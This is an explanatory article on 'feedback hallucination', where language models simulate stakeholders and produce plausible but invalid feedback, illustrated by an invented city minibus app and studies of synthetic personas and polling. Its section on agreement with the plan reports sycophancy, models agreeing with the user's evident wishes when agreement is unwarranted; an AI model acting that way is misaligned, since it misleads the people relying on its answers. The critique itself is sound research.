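# Feedback hallucination in AI-simulated stakeholder input, and the human validation it needs

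## What simulated stakeholder feedback is, and when it is invalid

Simulated stakeholder feedback is text that a language model produces when asked to answer as a stakeholder, meaning a person or group that a design, service or policy will affect. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, is a computer program, trained on a very large body of writing, that continues a text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Designers, town planners, pollsters and market researchers use simulated feedback to learn what people might think of a plan before asking them, and sometimes instead of asking them.

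"Synthetic user", "synthetic respondent" and "silicon sample" all refer to a simulated stakeholder, which is a language model instructed to answer as a stakeholder. Partnership on AI's *Synthetic Participants AI Agents*, a working draft, defines synthetic participants as generated profiles that imitate a person or group "in lieu of talking to real people with those characteristics". A digital twin is a simulated stakeholder built from data about one real person. *AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), a survey of systems that imitate humans, cites a project that simulated the attitudes and behaviour of 1,052 real individuals in this way.

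### How a team gets feedback from a model

A persona is a written description of a type of user or stakeholder. Designers were writing personas long before they had language models, often from interviews or other data about real users. A prompt is the text that a user gives to a model, and a persona prompt contains a persona and an instruction to reply in character.

In an invented example, a city runs a minibus for disabled residents, who book their trips by phone, and it wants to replace the phone line with an app. Its staff write a persona of a 67-year-old woman who uses a wheelchair, lives alone and travels to a clinic twice a week. They vary the age, disability and district until they have 1,000 personas. They add to each one a description of the app, some drawings of its screens and the question "Would you accept booking by app instead of by phone, and why?" A script sends the prompts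 to the model and collects the replies in a spreadsheet. The answer is yes in 780 of them, and the reasons are fluent and sound sensible ("I could finally book at night instead of waiting on hold"). By the end of the afternoon, the city has a 78% acceptance figure.

*Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) describes a similar general procedure, in which researchers prime a model with descriptions of individuals, treat its outputs as a proxy for those individuals' decisions, and usually repeat the step many times to create a sample. Companies sell the same thing as a service. Salminen, Amin and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of Large Language Models in HCI*, give the example of a customer who types in "a low-income, immigrant parent in Oakland who does not speak English" and gets back interview transcripts and research notes, although no such parent was interviewed. Some services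 also let the customer upload data from real users. Simulated feedback is attractive partly because of its speed and cost, and partly because, as Schmidt et al. (2024) suggest, a model is in effect a huge store of experiences that people have written down.

To produce "1,000 simulated residents", the software may send 1,000 separate requests, one for each persona, or a single request that describes the whole population and asks for many different answers. *What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) calls the second approach a mega-persona. In both cases one model wrote every reply, so 1,000 is the number of outputs, not the number of people who know something about the minibus.

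### What participation meant before simulation

Participatory design is design in which the people affected take part in the decisions, not only in the testing. It began in Scandinavian workplaces. *Designing Democracy* recounts how the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard and his collaborator Olav Terje Bergo worked with the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union in the early 1970s on a project about planning and control. A history from Bauhaus Dessau lists its successors as DEMOS in Sweden (1975–79) and DUE in Denmark (1977–80). According to Sjögren and Sundblad in *Co-operative Design*, the Nordic graphic workers' unions then initiated UTOPIA in 1981, though Bauhaus Dessau dates its start to 1980. The unions wanted more than a chance to comment on finished systems. Pelle Ehn, in *Scandinavian Design*, traces the work to a commitment to industrial democracy and describes its subject as resources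 and control in design and use. According to *Creating Conditions Participation*, one strand, which researchers called the collective resource approach, developed techniques for workers to influence the design and use of computers at their own workplace.

City planning has a similar concern. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Sherry Arnstein (1969) ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens have over the end product. She classed the two lowest rungs, manipulation and therapy, as non-participation because officials use them to "educate" or "cure" people instead of involving them. She called the middle rungs (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism because people may hear and speak but have no assurance of influence. The top rungs are partnership, delegated power and citizen control. Attitude surveys are a form of consultation, which Arnstein thought could be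 a legitimate step but was "a sham" on its own. She argued that without a redistribution of power, participation lets those in charge claim that they considered all sides while only some sides benefit. *The urban right to AI* (2026) applies the ladder to AI governance, on the ground that participation is about how power is distributed rather than how many people attend.

The city's exercise looks like an attitude survey, but it falls below the consultation rung of the ladder because the city has consulted nobody. If the city then announced that 78% of disabled residents accept the app, the exercise would be nearer the bottom, because the city would be presenting a substitute for participation as the real thing. Better predictions would not change this. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) borrows from participatory design the distinction between a community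 as subject, which others observe and model, and a community as participant, whose knowledge and priorities shape the process. Even if the 78% figure were exactly right, disabled residents would have had no part in deciding to ask about an app. This objection concerns power, while the idea of feedback hallucination addresses the separate question of whether the 78% is good evidence.

### Four kinds of feedback hallucination

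Feedback hallucination is simulated feedback that is plausible but does not match the views, needs or experiences of the stakeholders it is attributed to. The fault may be in a single reply or in the set of replies as a whole, and it takes at least four forms.

The most obvious kind of invalid feedback is an invented experience. Suppose one reply reads, "Since my hip operation the app has been a lifesaver, I book from bed." The app exists only as drawings, and nobody had the operation. Kuric and colleagues found replies like this when they ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 through twelve first-click tests, in which a person looks at a still picture of a screen and clicks where they would go to complete a task. Real organisations had already run these tests with a total of 3,431 participants. The generated answers included complaints about loading speed, which a still picture does not have, praise for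 icons that were not in the picture, and claims of extensive experience with services that people seldom need. All three researchers work for UXtweak, a company whose platform runs such tests with real participants, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome, but whether an icon is in a picture is a matter of fact.

A preference attributed to the wrong people is harder to spot, because somebody does hold it. Suppose a persona describes a young man with a learning disability, and the reply welcomes the app because "my family can see where I am". His parents might well want that, but he might hate it. Olteanu and colleagues report an argument by Wang and co-authors that language models tend to "misportray" demographic groups, generating the views outsiders have of a group in place of its members' own. This is a problem for a service like the minibus, because relatives, carers and professionals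 have probably written much of what there is to read about disabled people's transport.

A third possibility is the wrong distribution of views, where each opinion in the spreadsheet is one that some rider holds, but the proportions are wrong. Perhaps younger riders are keen on the app and most older riders are firmly against it, so that far fewer than 78% would accept it. Wang and co-authors also describe a tendency to "flatten" groups, or treat them as monoliths, and Kuric and colleagues' tests show what this can look like. The generated ratings peaked at the highest or second-highest score whatever the question was. The shape of the human ratings varied by question, as people sometimes nearly all agreed, sometimes spread out evenly and sometimes split into camps. The distribution of generated clicks also differed significantly from the human one in 53% of tasks.

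Last, the simulated feedback may omit an objection. Some minibus riders go to hospital for dialysis and cannot know exactly when they will be finished. At present they ring the dispatcher from the ward, and she sends the bus later. The app will ask for a return time the day before. If none of the 1,000 replies mentions this, a reader could check every line of the spreadsheet and find nothing false, but the city would still miss what may be the strongest reason to keep the phone line.

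Kuric and colleagues found omissions of this sort. In some cases most of the human participants had raised the same point unprompted, for example that the screen offered no obvious way to do the task, while the generated replies focused on stock topics such as redundancy or overly formal language. The model's criticism was usually mild and general, and included nothing like the human reports that ended in "I gave up". *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026), which uses networks of simulated stakeholders to list the possible harms of chatbot companions, also acknowledges that harms rooted in cultural, emotional or marginalised perspectives "may be misrepresented or missed". Salminen and colleagues advise against using synthetic users at all for marginalised populations and for novel products with unpredictable requirements, and both conditions seem to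 apply to the minibus app.

Removing or correcting bad replies therefore solves only part of the problem. The city could delete the hip operation and correct the young man's preference, and it would still have the wrong percentage and no mention of dialysis.

### Unsupported feedback and false feedback

People who call simulated feedback "made up" may mean that it is unsupported or that it is false. Feedback is unsupported if no one said it, so no interview, letter or survey answer contains it. It is false if the people to whom the city attributes it would deny it. Feedback can be one without the other. Suppose the model generates "I would miss talking to the dispatcher" for a persona aged 80. No one said this, so it is unsupported, but many 80-year-old riders might agree with it. Conversely, a rider may have written to the city two years ago that she would welcome an app, and have since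 lost most of her sight. Her letter supports the statement, but she would now deny it.

The City of Greater Dandenong's *When AI makes things* describes how staff at this Australian council asked Copilot to condense more than 50 pages of residents' written feedback and social media comments into a summary report. The draft looked polished, but on closer reading the staff found that some of the quotes and themes were fabricated. Although Copilot was supposed to summarise real residents' feedback rather than play the residents, it still produced feedback that no one gave. When the staff queried one passage, Copilot replied that there was "no explicit or consistent evidence in the data" for it. That reply was also generated text, so the staff would have to confirm it in the files. The files could establish only that the passage had no support in the feedback collected. Some residents may still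 hold that view, and the council would have to ask them to find out. Whatever residents think, a made-up quotation is wrong because it reports that somebody wrote something they did not.

Kuric and colleagues treat the two faults as one when they describe responses with "no support in human data or objective reality". Praise for an icon that is not on the screen is false, as the picture shows. A design suggestion that none of the human participants made is only unsupported by that sample, and a larger sample might have included it.

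Reading the replies more carefully does not settle whether a statement has support or whether it is true. Support depends on whether a record exists elsewhere, and truth depends on the riders. If the sentence "I could finally book at night" appeared twice in the city's files, once in a rider's letter and once in the model's output, the wording would not show which was which, or whether riders in general would agree. A reader can catch a contradiction, or an impossibility such as a long history with an app that does not exist yet, but most replies contain neither.

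The checks therefore have to come from outside the text. Grounding tests whether each simulated statement is supported by tying it to a record of something a real person said or did. Human validation tests whether the simulated feedback is true by comparing it with what real stakeholders say or do before anyone relies on it. Until the city has done that validation, its 78% is provisional input and cannot by itself settle the decision about the phone line.

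### An unsettled term

"Feedback hallucination" is not an established term in this sense. Searches of the web and of preprints found no source in participatory design that introduced it, and the only exact use they found is from machine learning, where it means something else. *Be My Tutor* (Byeon, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains two language models by having each criticise the other's answers to science questions. With a generic prompt, the model acting as tutor sometimes produced a critique unrelated to the problem, which the paper calls feedback hallucination. In its example, the problem is about a damped oscillator, a swinging system that gradually loses energy, but the critique discusses the density and stability of materials.

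Education research describes a related problem in AI comments on students' work. *On Assessing the Faithfulness of LLM-generated Feedback on Student Assignments* notes that such comments can be as fluent as an instructor's and still be wrong or irrelevant to the assignment. *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025) sorts the errors by whether they conflict with the student's submission, the rest of the comment, or the facts of the subject.

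In both fields the model comments on a text that can be consulted, and Byeon and colleagues use that text in their remedy. The tutor model must first name one technical concept from the question, and the software discards the critique if that concept does not appear in the question's wording. A similar filter would remove very few of the minibus replies, because nearly all of them, including those no rider would recognise, would be about the app, the phone line and the bus.

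## How a language model produces feedback that no stakeholder gave

### From prompt to reply

One of the city's 1,000 prompts is about a 67-year-old woman who uses a wheelchair. The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. For example, "Yes" might get a probability of 0.8, "No" 0.1, and all other tokens together 0.1. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If it draws "Yes", the model continues a reply that begins with "Yes", and may produce "I could finally book at night instead of waiting on hold". The reason in the spreadsheet is a likely continuation of the answer, and may have played no part in producing that answer. Some newer models generate a passage of reasoning before they reply, but they generate it in the same way.

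No rider enters into this at any stage. What the city wants to know, for each possible answer *a*, is

P(*a*) = the share of its riders who would give answer *a*, each in their own situation.

What it gets is

Q(*a*) = the average, over its personas, of the probability that the model generates answer *a* from that persona and prompt.

P depends on the riders, while Q depends on the model's training, the list of personas and the wording of the prompt. The two may be close if many people have written about a question and their writing reflects how opinion is divided, but nobody has written about this app. The difference Q − P is the bias of the simulation, and it has several causes.

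### Guessing where a person would say "I don't know"

A rider who has seen only drawings of the app may well say that she doesn't know whether she would accept it. Models seldom give that answer. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 personas, each from one real participant's recorded answers to the European Social Survey. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answer 15 of the survey's attitude questions as each persona. Out of 210,000 answers expected from each model, Gemini failed to give a usable one 18 times and GPT-5-mini once. The paper's counts imply that at least 1,539 of the 14,000 real participants (11%) left one or more of the same questions without a valid answer. The comparison is not quite fair, because the prompt told the models to select exactly one of the listed options, but a city that wants complete data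 will probably give the same instruction.

Calibration is another reason to expect guessing, apart from the instruction, as Kalai and Vempala (2023) argue in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, in their sense, if the statements it generates with a given probability appear about that often, on average, in real text. Training on text pushes a model towards calibration because it trains the model to predict what people write.

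Their argument is about arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday, and where. Assume that the training text contains only true statements. Some of these facts appear in it many times, some once, and many others not at all. By a standard statistical estimate, the chance that the next document contains a new fact is about equal to the share of facts that have appeared exactly once so far. A calibrated model must therefore put about that much probability on statements outside its training text. It cannot tell which of them are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of this probability falls on falsehoods. The result is a lower bound:

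hallucination rate ≥ share of facts that appear exactly once − miscalibration − small correction terms.

If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The bound does not apply to facts that appear many times, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for models to hallucinate those. They give the notes of public meetings as an example of text full of facts found nowhere else. One minibus rider's remark at a transport committee would be such a fact, if someone recorded it.

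In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to models that answer prompts and may reply "I don't know". They argue that later training fails to teach models to give this reply more often because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, so a developer who tunes a model for high scores tunes it to guess. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

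Das and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Innovation* that neither giving up calibration nor collecting more text is enough to prevent hallucination. They say that a model innovates if it puts any probability on statements outside its training data. Let U be the number of such statements, and suppose that at most K of them are true and that each is equally likely to be true. Any unseen statement the model generates then has at most a K/U chance of being true, so a model that innovates also hallucinates with probability of at least 1 − K/U. When U is enormous, that probability is close to 1. A model could avoid this by only repeating its training text, but a model that gives an opinion on an unbuilt app has gone beyond that text.

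The theory fits the invented hip operation in the minibus replies, because that is an arbitrary fact. It fits opinions less well, because unseen statements about opinions are not all equally likely to be true. "Small buttons would be hard for me" is a better guess about riders in their eighties than "I would miss the smell of the phone", and a model can learn that sort of regularity. There is also no fact about whether a 67-year-old persona accepts the app, since she does not exist. Her reply can be right or wrong only as a claim about riders like her. Das and Srivastava's own experiment overlooks this. They trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and had judges decide whether each generated text could be a review, so a well-formed review from a customer who never existed would count as valid.

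### What a short persona leaves open

The city's persona describes a woman by her age, wheelchair, home and clinic. It omits whether she owns a smartphone, whether her hands shake, whether her daughter makes her bookings and whether she knows in advance when her appointment will end. A real rider would use these facts to answer the question, but the model has to answer without them.

Suchecki and Florès measured this with personas that each listed 31 things about a real person: the country, nine facts such as age, household size and health, and how much the person cared about 21 values such as safety, tradition or adventure. These attributes accounted for only 19% of the variance in the people's own answers, so most of what made people answer differently was not in the descriptions. If the models had answered like people drawn at random from those who fit each persona, the figure for them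 should have been about the same. On the same scale, it was 62% for Gemini and 47% for GPT-5-mini.

The models gave the answer typical of the profile. Their answers correlated at 0.59 (Gemini) and 0.55 (GPT-5-mini) with the estimated average answer of people with that profile, whereas real people's answers correlated with it at only 0.44. The models' answers correlated less with those of the real person behind each persona, at 0.28 and 0.26. The attribute closest in meaning to the question tended to dominate the model's answer. For a question about climate change, that might be the item on caring for nature. When Suchecki and Florès withheld the leading attribute, the second-ranked one became dominant for 13 of the 15 questions.

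Running the prompt again does not recover the individual differences that a persona leaves out. The study ran 1,000 personas three times through GPT-5-mini, and the variation between runs was 12% of the variation in human answers that the persona leaves unexplained. Longer personas may not help much either, since according to the study, extra detail can make answers more predictable without restoring those differences. The gap in predictability between human and model answers remained when the analysis allowed for careless survey responses by assuming that human answers were only half reliable. The study covers two models and one prompt format, in which the models played "a consumer", and its questions were about social and political attitudes rather than bus bookings. Still, it suggests how the city could get 1,000 sensible replies and no mention of dialysis. Waiting on a ward for an uncertain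 discharge is not typical of 67-year-olds in wheelchairs, and the persona did not include it.

### Groups as outsiders see them

What is "typical" also depends on whose text the model learned from. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) point out in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* that online text is seldom labeled with its author's identity. A blind woman who writes about immigration does not usually mention that she is blind. The phrase "a person with impaired vision" is more likely to appear in text about such people, which anyone may have written. A prompt that names the identity therefore draws on what others have written about the group.

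To test this, they recruited 3,200 people in the United States and covered 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. Members of a group answered open-ended questions as themselves, and people outside it answered as they imagined a member would. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, also answered as members of each group, with 100 replies for each group and question. They then used six measures of similarity to check whether the models' replies were closer to those of the members or the outsiders.

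When models were asked what it is like to have a given identity in American society, their replies as a person with impaired vision were significantly closer to those of outsiders than to those of group members in 18 of 24 comparisons (six measures for each of four models). For a non-binary person, the count was 16. On political questions, the counts were 27 of 48 for a person with impaired vision and 32 of 48 for a non-binary person. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote about being unable to see images of crowds at the border, which a sighted person might imagine to be on a blind person's mind. The effect was weaker or absent for many other groups, and it disappeared in narrow tasks such as judging whether a message is offensive.

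Wang and colleagues found that names associated with a group, such as Darnell Pierre, often brought the model's replies closer to those of Black participants than the label "Black man" did. Using names would not help in the minibus case, because a name does not indicate a disability. Wang and colleagues also note that carers and relatives of autistic people have pressed for medical treatment, while autistic people wanted accommodation and less stigma.

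In the same experiment, 100 generated replies within a group differed from one another less than 100 human ones did, for nearly every model, group and measure. When the researchers sorted the replies into five categories, those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to fall into only three. Raising the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, did not solve the problem. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 was producing gibberish, and its replies were still less varied than people's by three of the four measures.

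The training objective is a doubtful explanation for this flattening. As Kalai and Vempala note, the objective amounts to making the model's distribution of text match that of its training data, and a perfect match would include rare views as well as common ones. Wang and colleagues do attribute the flattening to the objective, which they say rewards a model for the most likely text, and they expect it to persist for as long as developers train models that way.

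Later experiments point to the next stage, in which developers train a model to follow instructions. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to choose between options at stated odds. Told to pick A 70% of the time and B 30%, GPT-4o picked A in all 200 calls. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. In three families of models, the version trained to follow instructions missed the requested odds by more than the base version, which has only learned to predict text. In a fourth, the error grew with each further stage of training. The base models were also far from reliable, so the later training seems to amplify an existing weakness. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compared three such pairs of models on an American survey about economics, and the base models were consistently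 better at answering like individual respondents. The chatbots that a city's staff would normally use have all been trained to follow instructions.

Newer models still have the problem, though it can be less visible. Suchecki and Florès found that GPT-5-mini's answers had 62% of the variance of the human ones, and Gemini's had 87%. Much of Gemini's variance follows from the persona. Its answers differ across personas almost as much as people's answers do, but people who share a persona differ from one another far more than Gemini's replies for that persona do. Both models' answers to the 15 questions also varied along only about five independent dimensions, compared with nearly ten for people. These comparisons measure only how varied the answers are. The evidence here on whether replies resemble outsiders' views comes from 2023 models.

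### Agreement with the plan

The city's prompt describes an app that the city wants to introduce and asks whether the resident would accept it. A model trained to please may say yes because the prompt shows what the city wants. This tendency to agree with a user when agreement is not warranted is called sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) observed it in five AI assistants. They traced it partly to the human judgments that developers use in training, in which people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched their views.

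Those judgments enter through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they will prefer and gives it a score called a reward, and the developer adjusts the language model to produce replies with high rewards. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what this does to agreement. In the idealised case,

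new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward),

where β stands for how hard the developer pushes. Suppose that a model agrees with a mistaken user half of the time, and that every agreeing reply scores one point more than every correction. With β = 1, the odds of agreement are multiplied by e, about 2.7, and the rate of agreement rises from 50% to 73%. With β = 2 it reaches 88%. A small preference among the raters can thus become a large one in the model. If agreeing replies scored lower on average, a gentle push would reduce agreement instead. The effect is also weak where the original model nearly always gives the same answer, since there is little to reweight. An opinion about an unfamiliar booking app is probably not such a case.

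It is less clear than the early work suggested how much raters favour agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) separated warranted from unwarranted agreement in three sets of human judgments. Raters preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the preference was often strongest where the user was right. They also found that information given to a model along with a question can increase agreement after training. Placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised unwarranted agreement by about seven points on average across 14 models.

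Estimates of how often models are sycophantic depend heavily on the test. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an assistant with no special instructions agreed with users' stated opinions in 72% to 80% of cases. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) lists results from 58% to more than 90% for different kinds of agreement, and reports that two well-known tests ranked the same models in opposite orders. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) interprets earlier results as a sign that models agree more when users reveal their beliefs from the start. A prompt that begins with the city's plan reveals the user's beliefs in this way.

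Nearly all of this research is about a model that speaks as an assistant to a user, whereas in simulated feedback the designer is the user and the model speaks as someone else. Slides on synthetic participants from the National Academies list sycophancy among the reasons for scepticism and include the warning that models "tell us what we want to hear", but they contain no measurement of it in simulated respondents. Simulated feedback could even be more negative if the persona is of someone whom the training text portrays as hostile to technology. Kuric and colleagues' generated ratings clustered at the top of the scale whatever the question. Sycophancy would produce this pattern, but so would a general tendency to choose high scores.

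The city could easily test its prompt by describing the opposite plan, in which it drops the app and keeps the phone line, and asking the same personas whether they would accept that. Some might accept both plans, since a rider might be content with either. But if nearly every persona accepted whichever plan the prompt proposed, the city could learn little about the app from the 78%.

### Local facts that are not in the prompt

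Even a model with no tendency to agree could not object to something it has no information about. The dispatcher sends the bus late for dialysis patients by informal arrangement. If no document records the arrangement, it is not in the training text, and it is in the prompt only if a staff member knew of it and thought to include it. The same is true of a stop where the phone signal fails, or an earlier app that the city launched and abandoned.

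A 2026 analysis by C. Wang, which Suchecki and Florès cite, used the same European survey to compare each country's average answer with the average simulated answer. When the prompts did not name the country, the median correlation was −0.03, effectively zero. Adding the name raised it to 0.52, because the model could then draw on much of what it had learned about that country. There is much less text about a single city's minibus, so naming the city would probably help less.

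None of the sources here tests local knowledge directly, and the nearest evidence is about novel questions. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, from a survey firm with a commercial interest in the result, reports that models approximated opinion on much-asked, polarising topics such as Donald Trump's approval rating but predicted it badly on novel questions. This would be expected if the answers come from what others have already written. Staff can improve the answers by giving the model facts they have, such as the hours of the phone line, but they cannot supply what only riders and the dispatcher know, which is what a city consults people to learn.

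### Wording, model version and invented biography

The city might have got a different figure if it had asked "Would you mind losing the phone line?" People's answers depend on wording too, but a simulated figure can also change with details that don't appear in the final report. Suchecki and Florès review studies in which simulated answers shifted with the phrasing of the prompt, the order of its parts and the date the researchers ran it. In their own study, they kept the order of attributes and answer options fixed, and they acknowledge that the format may have shaped the results.

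The date matters because the companies that run the models change them. If the city repeats the exercise next spring and gets 70%, the change may come from a software update, and it can't show that opinion has moved because neither run measured opinion. The choice of supplier also matters. In the European comparison, the two models received identical personas and questions, but each shifted the general level of the answers by a different amount.

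The persona can also introduce variation when a model writes it. To make the woman of 67 more lifelike, the staff could ask the model for a paragraph about her life. It might generate a retired teacher who video-calls her grandchildren every Sunday. This invented detail then enters the prompt as if it were data and makes a "yes" to the app more likely. Suchecki and Florès took every attribute from the survey for this reason. They argue that if a model had written the descriptions, part of the match between persona and answer would have been coherence that the model itself created. The feedback would be more vivid and coherent, which a reader could easily take as a sign of truth.

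Jang and colleagues reduced the error against real survey results by 21% by shuffling the answer options and rephrasing the question from one call to the next. This helped by spreading out answers that had been too concentrated, but it added no information about any respondent.

### Why more simulated respondents do not help

Faced with doubts about a survey, a team's instinct is to increase the sample. For simulated feedback this hardly touches the problem, and a little algebra shows why. Let *p* be the true share of riders who would accept the app, *q* the share of "yes" replies that the model would give over an unlimited number of personas of the same kind, and *m* the share it gives in N replies. The error can be split in two:

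*m* − *p* = (*m* − *q*) + (*q* − *p*).

The first part is the luck of the draw, which averages out to zero. The second is the bias, which is the same in every reply. Squaring both sides and taking the average over many repetitions removes the cross term, and leaves

average squared error = (*q* − *p*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)/N,

or bias squared plus variance divided by N, provided that the replies are independent. N appears only in the last term.

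Suppose that 55% of riders would actually accept the app, and that the model's long-run figure is the spreadsheet's 78%. The bias squared is 0.23², or 0.0529. With 1,000 replies, the other term is 0.78 × 0.22 / 1,000, or about 0.00017. The usual 95% margin of error is then 2.6 points, so the city could report "78%, plus or minus 2.6" and be 23 points wrong. With 100,000 replies, the margin shrinks to about a quarter of a point, but the figure is still 23 points wrong. A random sample of five real riders who answered truthfully would have a typical error of about 22 points, by the same formula without the bias. That is slightly smaller than the error from 1,000 simulated riders. Five answers are still too few to decide the future of a phone line, but their wide margin of error would make that obvious.

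The formula understates the uncertainty in the simulation because the replies are not independent in the way it assumes. Jang and colleagues tested 100 combinations of persona and survey question, running each one 50 times. In 57 of them, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time. Repeated calls therefore add almost no information, and most of the variation in the city's spreadsheet comes from the list of personas, which the staff wrote. The 2.6 points describe how far the figure might move if the staff wrote another 1,000 personas in the same way. The effect of the prompts' wording does not average out either, since all 1,000 prompts share it.

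The personas may be a waste of effort. Jang and colleagues estimated the results of 100 questions from real American surveys in two ways: by pooling the answers of 100 personas, and by asking the model once, with no persona, what percentage of people would give each answer. To match the real results, 46% of the pooled answers would have had to move to a different option, compared with 22% for the single estimate. *Emulate or Estimate?* found that instruction-trained models were generally better than their base versions at estimating a distribution directly. A direct estimate also has the advantage of looking like one guess by one model. But an estimate that puts a fifth of the answers in the wrong place is still poor, and these questions came from national surveys and were not about one city's buses.

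Generating more replies is also a poor way to find a missing objection. Suppose 6% of riders are dialysis patients who would mention the uncertain return time if asked. Among 50 riders chosen at random, the chance of hearing this objection at least once is 1 − 0.94⁵⁰, or about 95%. If the model generates it once in 100,000 replies, the chance that it appears in the city's 1,000 simulated replies is about 1%.

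## How far simulated answers depart from people's answers

The 23-point error in the minibus example is invented. Researchers measure real errors by putting the same questions to people and to a model and comparing the answers. They have done this for opinion polls, elections and tests of website designs. Some simulated answers were very close to people's and others were badly wrong, and it would have been hard to tell which were which without the human answers.

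### Opinion polls

*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026) reports one of the most detailed comparisons. Researchers at Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, repeated three surveys from January, March and April 2026 with digital twins of people who had answered the originals. They simulated 6,700 people in January, 3,398 in March and 4,981 in April, all from a standing panel of randomly selected American adults. They left out some of the January participants because of the cost of running the model.

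Each twin was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with a long prompt about one person. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), the prompt included details such as the person's age, income, county, religious attendance, disability and recent votes, along with 71 of their answers to a 2025 survey about political values and issues. It also included notes by a second model, GPT-5.1, on what a social scientist might infer from the profile. The software then gave the twin the survey one question at a time and added each answer to the prompt so that later answers could be consistent with earlier ones. By comparison, the description of the city's 67-year-old woman contains four facts.

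Even so, the simulated results were wrong by 12 percentage points on average across the three surveys, according to Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026). This is the average gap between the percentage of people and the percentage of twins who gave the same answer. For example, 37% of people and 49% of twins said that abortion should be legal in most cases, a gap of 12 points.

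The researchers also ran the January survey on GPT-5.1. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) gives an average error of 11.4 points for Opus and 13.3 for GPT, so the two were about equally accurate overall. They nevertheless produced very different pictures of the country:

| Answer | People | Opus 4.6 twins | GPT-5.1 twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied with the way things are going in the country | 69% | 70% | 100% |
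| There are clear solutions to most big issues | 56% | 25% | 57% |
| Abortion should be legal in all or most cases | 60% | 62% | 48% |
| Abortion should be illegal in all cases | 11% | 0% | 4% |
| Approve very strongly of Donald Trump (his 2024 voters only) | 65% | 46% | 88% |

An average error does not show whether a reader would draw the wrong conclusion. On abortion, the average gap across the four possible answers was about 10 points for both models. Opus's simulated answers still put the majority on the correct side, while GPT's narrowly favored making abortion illegal.

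The models did very well on some questions. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) lists 23 questions from the January survey on which at least one model had an average error of 5 points or less, including whether people have a retirement account, how concerned they are about the cost of housing and whether they have recently taken part in a political campaign or protest. But the questions on which GPT did best were almost entirely different from those on which Opus did best, and neither model was consistently good at any one topic. A team therefore could not have decided beforehand to rely only on, say, the questions about money.

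The twins did no better on questions Pew had asked before. The three surveys contained more than 120 of these, and the average error on them was also 12 points. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that models come close on frequently polled topics such as Trump's approval rating, which the twins also got wrong. Between January and April, his approval fell from 37% to 34% among people, while the twins gave 46% both times. Pew's polls had last found approval near 46% in February 2025, so anyone using the twins to track opinion would have started with a figure about a year out of date and missed the decline.

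Events too recent for the model's training data caused further errors. After a war between the United States, Israel and Iran began on 28 February 2026, 36% of people and 48% of twins approved of the American strikes. Among Democrats, approval was 9% for both people and twins. But 94% of the Democratic twins thought the conflict would leave the Iranian people worse off, 38 points more than the 56% of actual Democrats who thought so.

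Republicans were harder to simulate. 93% of their twins approved of the strikes, but only 67% of actual Republicans did. Republican twins also accounted for nearly all of the error in Trump's simulated approval rating. The error sometimes ran the other way, as when 67% of Republicans found it acceptable for immigration officers to cover their faces at work but only 35% of their twins did. Smith and colleagues name Black adults as another group with especially large errors. In a separate chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith and colleagues (2026) add that the twins tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. If the city's simulated younger riders love the app and the older ones hate it, some of that contrast may come from the model.

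A model could probably achieve smaller errors than these. Pew Research Center acknowledges that asking a model directly for a percentage generally gives a more accurate total than adding up twins' answers. Its researchers used twins to see where the answers went wrong, and for whom. They also accept that newer models might do better. Pew has an interest in the result because its work depends on the value of polling real people, but its comparison includes the questions on which the twins did well.

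### Rare answers and uncertainty

The twins lost much of the variety in people's answers. In the three human surveys, every answer to every question was chosen by at least one person. In the simulated surveys, Pew Research Center found that 47% of questions had at least one answer that no twin chose. Fewer than 1% of the twins chose some answer on 66% of questions, compared with only 1% of questions in the human surveys.

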